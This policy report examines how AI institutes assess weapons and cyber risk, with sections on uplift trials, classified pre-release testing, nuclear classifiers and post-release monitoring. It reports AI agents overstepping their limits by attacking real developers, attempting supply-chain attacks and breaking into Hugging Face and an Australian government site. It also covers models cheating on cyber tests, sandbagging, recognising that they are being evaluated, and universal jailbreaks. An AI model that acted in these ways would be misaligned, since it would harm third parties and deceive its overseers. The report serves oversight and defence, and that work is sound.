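Righetti's real estimates have the same problem. His range for how many trained biologists would attempt such an attack runs from 0.03 to 3 per million each year, a hundredfold difference. His range for deaths is just as wide, but his range for the chance that the virus spreads is only fourfold. If a future model crossed his thresholds for both laboratory help and attack planning, with no new safeguards in place, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

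But that last figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) gave a middle estimate of 8,000, with a similarly wide range. For the risk without AI, Righetti traces most of the uncertainty to the motives of trained biologists and the severity of the worst epidemics. Intelligence and health agencies could therefore do more than AI testers to narrow the estimate.

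### What uplift studies have found

An institute can best estimate its own part of the formula with a human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the AI model and others attempt it without. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that such studies are common for weapons risks because reliable estimates of rare catastrophes are lacking. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and called for a sound threat model and a robust way to test it.

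The strongest test since then is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters.

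Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

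This was much less than experts had expected. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. But because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. At the upper end of its margin of error, AI would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial can't quite rule out a ten-point increase, the size that Righetti, one of its senior authors, had proposed as a trigger.

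*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) changes how one should read the result, based on a later analysis of participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the core tasks included choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which people could do entirely at a computer. According to the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 went on to complete the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

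Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. That is a respectable rate for beginners, although those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence that the difficulty of laboratory work will keep stopping novices. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

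AI has helped people much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants had no scientific or technical background and 47 did. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so people who learn to use them well could gain even more.

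The UK institute's results support the same conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute checked in a real laboratory whether such plans were feasible. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews the mixed evidence, suggests that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. Agencies would do well to estimate AI's effect on planning and on laboratory work separately, and to repeat the laboratory estimate with current models.

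Agencies also have to decide what to compare a model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote laboratory plans for recreating a virus usable as a weapon, with help from either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. This comparison is a fair test of whether Beam adds anything to what attackers can already download. However, the trial was too small for statistical significance and included no laboratory work.

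If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each small increase can look acceptable while the total help available to attackers keeps growing. An institute can avoid this by also comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as a group working without AI.

### DualChem and the choice of chemistry

A human trial takes months, so institutes also use benchmarks, which are much quicker to run on a new model. One is DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test from Scale and the US institute. The best models answered only about two-thirds of its questions correctly.

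The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government also has to interpret the results and make the policy decisions. This division of work is sensible because a company can find experts to write hard questions about molecular design and synthesis, but it doesn't know which chemical threats the security agencies consider most likely.

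The most useful finding for a threat model is that the models were willing to answer questions they had flagged as dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not. Their ratings of how serious a question was also differed significantly from those of experts. An agency therefore can't assume that refusals remove the most dangerous help, because the questions a model declines may be the harmless ones.

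Defence chemists could use the threat model to identify which DualChem questions correspond to real obstacles for an attacker, and look at the accuracy scores on those questions separately. Even then, DualChem measures the quality of a model's answers and not what a person achieves with them, so someone still has to estimate the change in the attacker's chance of success.

The US institute has staff for both parts of this work. CAISI says its chemistry and biology team develops evaluations with experts elsewhere in government. Another team studies how much AI raises people's productivity and checks whether benchmarks are valid and predict real performance. It also writes guidance on measurement for readers including the intelligence agencies.

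### Where the method can fail

The most common criticism is that test scores may not predict real harm. Hong and colleagues' trial supports this, since models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave novices little help in the laboratory. Experts had expected the novices to benefit more. Experts have also underestimated what models can do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey in which 46 specialists predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but tests then showed that it already had. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that biological data are uncertain and vary from place to place, which makes it hard to establish even what people can do without AI.

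NIST's approach is to start with the tests that take the fewest resources. If a model fails one that is easier than the real task, the testers can reasonably conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability, provided they have tried hard to get its best performance. If it passes, or the result is unclear, they move on to slower and more realistic tests.

Quick screening tests worked better when models were weaker. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, so a quick test can now clear few of the leading models. Human trials are slower. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time newer models were available.

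Anterola and colleagues work through a numerical example for cyberattacks but decline to give a threshold for biology, because they consider the evidence too thin. Instead, they use the formula to show which evidence is missing. This is useful, but a minister who must decide about a model this week will still have to rely on judgement.

Secrecy could also let a mistake survive for years, if the intelligence agency's estimate of attempts decides the answer and nobody outside may see how the agency arrived at it. Hong's trial shows how easily errors occur. Its original data wrongly suggested that 56 people had chosen the right materials, and the error came to light only because another team could examine the notebooks.

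Agencies can reduce this problem by publishing the structure of the threat model and a range for each estimate, while keeping the sources secret. Righetti similarly withholds details of how he judged the chance of an epidemic, but publishes his range of 10% to 40% and an online calculator in which readers can try their own numbers. A critic can then see how much depends on the hidden reasoning. Within government, a second team with security clearances can make its own estimate before it sees the first one.

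NIST also recommends comparing past risk assessments with what actually happened. Large attacks are so rare that this will seldom show whether the final risk estimate was right, but agencies can check the smaller predictions behind it, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task.

Threats are harder to deal with when the threat model leaves them out. NIST's guide covers deliberate misuse, so it excludes harm that a model does without anyone intending it. A threat model that starts from hostile actors has no obvious place for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Australia had a similar problem in 2026, when its procedures for malicious hacking did not fit an OpenAI agent that had got into a government website.

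Agencies could adapt the formula by counting an AI system's opportunities to do serious harm instead of attackers' attempts, then estimating how often the system would take such an opportunity and get past human checks. Intelligence agencies would have less to contribute because their knowledge of hostile groups would not help. The institute and the developers would have to supply most of the numbers, and developers have an interest in low estimates.

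NIST suggests two ways to find gaps in the list. Developers can plan to add new threats as research reveals them, and can let outside experts experiment freely with unfinished versions of a model. Both methods still depend on someone recognising a threat.

For AI systems that do AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the usual rate of AI progress and acting when a model breaks the trend. This trigger doesn't require anyone to name the harm in advance. Faster progress could worsen several dangers at once, including loss of control. The agencies would still have to work out what harm to expect and which of them should deal with it, but they would know that their existing threat models might no longer hold.

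## How is an unreleased model tested with secret knowledge?

Testers take their questions from a threat model, but they can't put them to an unreleased AI model until its developer gives them access. Developers in Britain and the US do this voluntarily, so every test there starts with an agreement.

### The agreement with the developer

The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them memoranda of understanding. They give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety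 Institute*, notes that such memoranda are not legally binding.

The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI deal more directly with secret work. They "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and evaluators from across government may take part. The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

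By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say how many used classified material. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that all three companies' models would go through classified testing, but NIST's wording only allows for such testing.

The two announcements leave out terms that matter to developers, such as how long testers may keep a model and what happens if the company disputes a finding. The framework for hacking tests that the White House finished in August 2026 is probably more specific. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure while the government has access to a model. But the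 White House has kept the framework private, so a company that officials did not invite to their August meetings doesn't know what it would be agreeing to.

A top official said that the NSA wants access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported at the end of August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the voluntary programme.

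### Getting the model into a secure room

Testers can access a model in two main ways. They can send questions to the developer's servers, which is quick and keeps the model under the company's control. Or the developer can install a copy on computers the government has approved for secret work, as classified tests normally require.

Installing a copy is slow because few secure sites have the large numbers of specialised chips a frontier model needs, and it makes developers nervous because the file containing the model's parameters is among their most valuable assets. Under the August framework, officials would keep models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Employees would also have limited access to the models during the review. Fortune (2026) takes these employees to be the company's own staff. If so, the restriction would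 considerably hamper developers, whose engineers normally spend the last weeks before a release fixing faults.

Developers frequently give the US institute versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary model may refuse a question about a pathogen, leaving testers unable to tell whether it could have answered. Testers use the version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, which is also what someone who stole it or defeated its safeguards could use it for. To find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat, they need the version that the public will use. Readers can easily misread a published score if they don't know which version was tested.

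A model with hacking tools and no safeguards is itself dangerous. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that in July 2026 models took unauthorised actions, some of which targeted real software developers, in 10 of 122 runs of a UK cyber test. By October the UK institute (AISI) had changed the security of its test systems and said that more work remained. Classified computers are usually cut off from the internet, which prevents most such accidents. But isolation also removes the websites and software downloads that a real attacker's AI agent would use, so the model may do worse in the secure room than it would outside.

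### What secrecy adds and what it costs

AISI argued in 2024 that state testers are uniquely able to build national security information into their evaluations. In an unclassified hacking test, engineers invent a company network and attack it with publicly known methods. A classified test can copy the layout of a real military network, include software flaws that only the government knows about, and follow the methods of a particular foreign hacking group. Weapons scientists can ask the model about the exact step at which a past weapons programme failed. Secret questions are also unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

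When a tester types secret information into a model, the computer's logs of the conversation become classified, though the model does not normally learn from what it is told during a test. If the testers retrain a copy of the model on secret material to see how much it improves, that copy must also stay in the secure room. The person best able to explain an odd answer may be an engineer at the company who lacks the security clearance to see it.

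Secrecy also limits who can check the test for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's classified hacking standard. These centres already have secure premises and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' assessment would take extra time, which the federation considers manageable.

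The result may itself be secret. Suppose a test checks whether a model can find a flaw in a radio the army still uses. Announcing that the model passed would reveal that the radio has a flaw. The testers might then be able to tell the developer only that the model is worryingly good at attacking communications equipment, which gives the developer's engineers little detail to work with.

For these reasons it makes sense to do as much of the testing as possible without classified information. Unclassified tests can show where a model is strong, and the few specialists with security clearance can then spend their time on the questions that require secrets.

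### The run and the two reports

In a typical test of an AI agent, testers give the model a goal, a set of software tools and a computing limit. They repeat the test several times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Then they look at how it got its result.

This last step takes more work than one might expect. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that is supposed to break into a server might find the password in a file the testers accidentally left behind, and an automatic scorer would count this as a success. The institute has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely.

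A developer needs detailed test results, such as the exact wording that got past a safeguard, so that it can repair the fault. Ministers want to know who could do harm with the model and what they can do about it before the release. In the US, agencies can send their comments through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to Axios, the hacking reviews under the August framework will involve officials from several parts of the administration. A developer could therefore receive conflicting advice unless one of those officials is responsible for reconciling it.

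### Where 30 days run short

Under Executive Order 14409, the government has up to 30 days with a covered frontier model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The government has not published a timetable, so the schedule below is an illustration of how a classified hacking test might fill the period.

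| Days | Work | What could cause a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The developer installs the model on approved computers, and both sides check that it performs as well there as at the company | Too few chips, or a faulty installation that makes the model look weak |
| 4–9 | Testers run unclassified tests to find the model's strengths | Test software written for older models |
| 8–16 | Cleared testers run the classified tests several times each | Too few people with both a clearance and AI skills |
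| 14–21 | Specialists study the logs and try again by hand where the model nearly succeeded | The specialists' other duties |
| 20–24 | Agencies agree on how serious the findings are, and officials decide what the developer may see | Disagreement between agencies, or a slow secrecy review |
| 24–28 | The developer receives the findings and changes the model or its safeguards | A fault that takes longer than four days to fix |
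| 28–30 | Testers check the changed model and report to senior officials | No time for a second repair |

Computing time is unlikely to be the main problem. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. The institute ran the test 12 times. If every run took five hours, all 12 would take 60 hours one after another, or five hours at the same time on 12 copies of the test network.

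Understanding the results takes longer. In an earlier test, the UK institute let models use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in a single run. That is roughly 75 million words, more than anyone can read in a month, so specialists have to rely on software to pick out the important passages.

The last week is the tightest, because any earlier delay shortens the time for repairs and for checking whether they worked. If the developer sends an improved version on day 15, the testers must either start again or finish testing a version that won't be released. Some tests take too long to fit into the schedule. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory, so for a new model an institute would have to rely on trials of older models and judge how much has changed.

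Officials encouraged companies in August to submit models as close to release as possible, Axios reports. The findings will then apply to the product people get, but the developer will have little time to act on them. Testing an earlier version leaves more time for repairs, but the final model is more likely to differ from the one tested. The institute's own agreements have no published time limit, so its staff could test early versions for months and keep the 30 days for the classified questions and a final check.

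### The UK institute's hacking tests

Britain provides the best public record of what state testers find. The UK institute has measured models' hacking abilities since 2023 and published several sets of results in 2026.

It uses two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests a particular skill. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, on which the model has to carry out every stage of an attack.

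In April 2026 the institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

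The Last Ones is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

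The institute later received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks how long an expert would need for the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every 8 months three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

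Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in the institute's narrower set every time, so those tasks had become too easy to measure how good it was. This is a particular problem for classified tests, which take longer to write and approve and could be useless for newer models in less than a year.

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. Designers plant a way into most such tests, but according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has no planted route, and its network had gone through threat modelling and a security design review. The models had to find a route that the designers didn't know about.

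AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models did so in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute tested all three with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

The National Cyber Security Centre responded with public advice. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models has changed the risk calculation for all organisations. British officials can respond publicly because the test is unclassified, even though people who see real attacks advised on it. A US developer whose model passes the NSA's classified threshold may find it much harder to tell customers what to prepare for.

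### The nuclear classifier

A civilian institute can do least alone in the field of nuclear weapons, and in the US this is partly because of the law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, or produce the material for them, is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. Most other American secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. The act calls this nuclear information Restricted Data, and the energy department inherited control of it from the Atomic Energy Commission.

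The act could in principle cover an answer that a chatbot pieces together from public sources. The government made a similar argument in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author said he had used only unclassified material. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so the courts never settled the question.

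A company can't write its own nuclear test because its staff could not lawfully look up the right answers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the energy department, had already given Anthropic a list of warning signs after red-teaming its Claude models for a year.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. It should flag a request for help with a weapon but allow a student's question about reactors.

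Checking the classifier was difficult because the agency could not share secret information and Anthropic could not share its users' private data. Anthropic therefore generated artificial conversations based on examples that the agency supplied. There were more than 300 of these test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on them, the agency checked its labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the classifier.

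Anthropic reports that in this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if the total was 300. With no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 or 4%.

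Even a tiny rate matters when the classifier monitors real users, almost none of whom are building a bomb. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are truly concerning, and that the classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would then flag about 1,100 conversations, and more than nine in ten would be harmless. (These numbers are invented.)

The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began to use it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with harmful requests and did not know it was running. That is encouraging, although people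 who write deliberately alarming prompts are easier to catch than someone who asks for the same help in small, innocent-looking pieces.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the agency. The method could also work for other weapons if the experts can describe what a suspicious conversation looks like without revealing the secret that makes it dangerous.

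### What a test cannot show

When a model completes a task, the testers know it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A failure is much weaker evidence of what the model can't do, because another tester might have succeeded with the same model by using better tools, a different prompt or more computing power.

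The UK institute (AISI) limited models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrower set of hacking tasks so that it could compare them over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on only five of the six longest tasks, but with no limit it solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI also expects that models would do better on its ranges with more than the 100 million tokens it allows there, and an attacker with enough money would not face such a limit.

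The other example is the first version of Mythos Preview, which failed the Cooling Tower range. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial systems, so the test revealed little about its skill at attacking industrial systems.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated part of its research platform and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can work out this much could behave better during a test than afterwards, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Classified tests may be especially easy to recognise, because ordinary use rarely involves asking about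 the layout of a military network from a computer with no internet connection.

Testers may uncover a model's hidden abilities by retraining it to perform a task or by examining its internal workings. Both methods need deeper access than a connection to the developer's servers usually provides, so how much testers can rule out depends partly on the access the agreement allows.

A test result applies to one version of a model. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the previous version, which had the same name. With only ten attempts, luck may explain some of the difference, but the newer version also solved a range that the older one could not. Developers keep changing models after release, and customers connect them to tools that the testers never tried. Repeating a classified test after every change is expensive, so the government needs a way to tell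 which changes are large enough to justify another test.

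## How do governments watch for new risks after release?

Once a model is public, criminals try to use it in ways that no tester thought of, and it may do damage that nobody intended. Governments therefore need to track what models can do, how people misuse them, and incidents in which an AI system itself causes harm.

A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write fake bank emails is misusing it. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server unasked, because that was the quickest way to finish its task, has caused an incident. Different bodies see such events first, and many have no duty to tell an AI safety institute.

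| What governments track | Who holds the data | How it reaches the others |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Institutes and developers | Published assessments, briefings for ministers and agencies, confidential reports to developers |
| Misuse | Developers see users' conversations; police and intelligence agencies have cases and suspects; cyber agencies receive reports of attacks | Voluntary reports from companies, joint projects, public warnings |
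| Incidents | Developers and victims; health agencies if people fall ill | Reports to the victim, to government or, in the EU, to the regulator; some public reports |

An institute can collect the first kind of data itself by testing each new model, but it depends on what others choose to share for most of the rest.

### The British trend figures

The UK institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025 and had not published a second by late November 2026. According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 but until then had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies. The report pools those two years of tests.

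The AI Security Institute found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time in 2025, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. Between 2023 and 2025, their success rate rose from 5% to 60% on simplified tasks testing the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Safeguards also improved. The institute's experts tested them by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get round a model's safeguards for almost any harmful request. Finding one for biological questions took about 10 minutes in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. The experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

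The December report used an eight-month doubling time for hacking tasks, which the institute revised to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate means nearly a threefold increase and the second nearly a sixfold one, so a cyber agency that planned its defences around the December figure would have badly underestimated the growth.

The trend also depends on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit changes both a model's score and how fast frontier models appear to improve. The institute now publishes results for individual models throughout the year, which is more useful than an annual report for anyone who has to act on them.

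### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US institute tests leading Chinese models to see how far they trail American ones. Other agencies can use the results to roughly estimate when anyone will be able to download, for free, a model with abilities that American companies now keep behind safeguards.

In April 2026 the institute, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. An average of nine scores would be misleading, because some tests are much harder than others. CAISI instead borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the whole table of results:

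**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converted ability to a points scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

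CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Models tend to do better on public questions, which may have been in their training data, and developers tend to highlight the tests that suit their products.

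An American agency might also want to find American models ahead. CAISI guarded against this by committing to a list of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it had installed the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

The next assessment found a smaller gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about equal overall to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. At hacking, it roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. It was still well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

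British tests produced similar results. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

CAISI also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious requests, such as those for help with sabotage, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build an attack step by step as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. However, none of the publicly known methods of hijacking an AI agent, such as hiding instructions in an email it reads, worked on it.

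### Models that nobody can recall

CAISI could run these tests without Z.ai's or DeepSeek's agreement because it downloaded both models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. Developers cannot withdraw access halfway through such a test or learn what the testers asked. CAISI notes that the same models might behave differently on their developers' servers, particularly in tests of safeguards.

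If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or switch the model off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so even if the developer takes down the original file, the copies on other people's computers will still work. People with copies can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In October 2026 AISI studied open-weight protein-design models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard worked well, but further training could undo it.

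It is therefore best to find problems before the weights come out, but there may be very little time to do so. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it jointly and published their findings on 23 July. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The first model of any kind to finish it, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only three months earlier.

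Four days gave network defenders little time to prepare for a release, but they could at least learn roughly what was coming. Z.ai allowed more time with its next model, GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that Japan's institute published its own assessment on 30 October, which found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Open-weight models let small institutes do this work without first winning a developer's trust.

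### Who sees misuse?

The developer of a closed model is best placed to detect its misuse, because every conversation passes through its servers. It can connect a user's separate questions about a pathogen, but it usually can't tell whether that user is a student or has a criminal record. Police and intelligence agencies may know about the person but not that they use a chatbot. Privacy law and company policy limit how freely developers and agencies can share information, so developers generally report only cases that already look serious.

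Governments also have to trust that the companies' monitoring works. An AISI team attacks frontier developers' internal monitoring systems to find out what those systems miss. AISI has also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the companies, by analysing 177,000 tools built for AI agents to learn what people use agents for. That kind of survey can reveal a shift towards, say, tools that move money, but it can't identify which users are stealing.

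When criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company sees the conversations. Evidence of misuse then comes from victims, seized computers and the traces that attackers leave in networks, so governments rely much more on cyber agencies and police. These agencies may still not be able to tell that AI was involved.

Agencies sometimes issue public warnings based on what they know. In June 2026 the Five Eyes partners told governments and company boards to prepare for attacks that use frontier AI. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Such a warning reaches many people, but an institute could use little of it to improve a test.

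If someone used a chatbot to help with a biological attack, the first sign would probably be an unusual infection noticed by hospital doctors or public health laboratories. Health agencies would try to establish whether the infection was natural, but a patient's blood sample would not show that the attacker had used a chatbot. To find that out, health officials would need the police to identify a suspect and a developer to search its records. The American institute's published list of partners includes no health agency, so someone would have to make those connections during the emergency.

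### Reporting incidents

Incidents with AI agents became a practical problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. The Australian government did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had got into its Medicare statistics site. In both cases, OpenAI held the records needed to understand the damage its systems had done.

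The UK institute had to report an incident of its own after AI agents in a hacking test targeted real software developers. In October, AISI followed its incident report with a study of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people will then install. AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour in simulations in September, and found that it attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Incident reporting is most useful when, as here, an accident shows testers a new behaviour to check for in every later model.

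It was also an easy case, since the institute had all the logs. Companies have reason not to report accidents to government, because reporting may expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity, and an unreported accident may never be discovered. The EU addresses this by legally requiring them to report serious incidents, and Australia plans to do the same.

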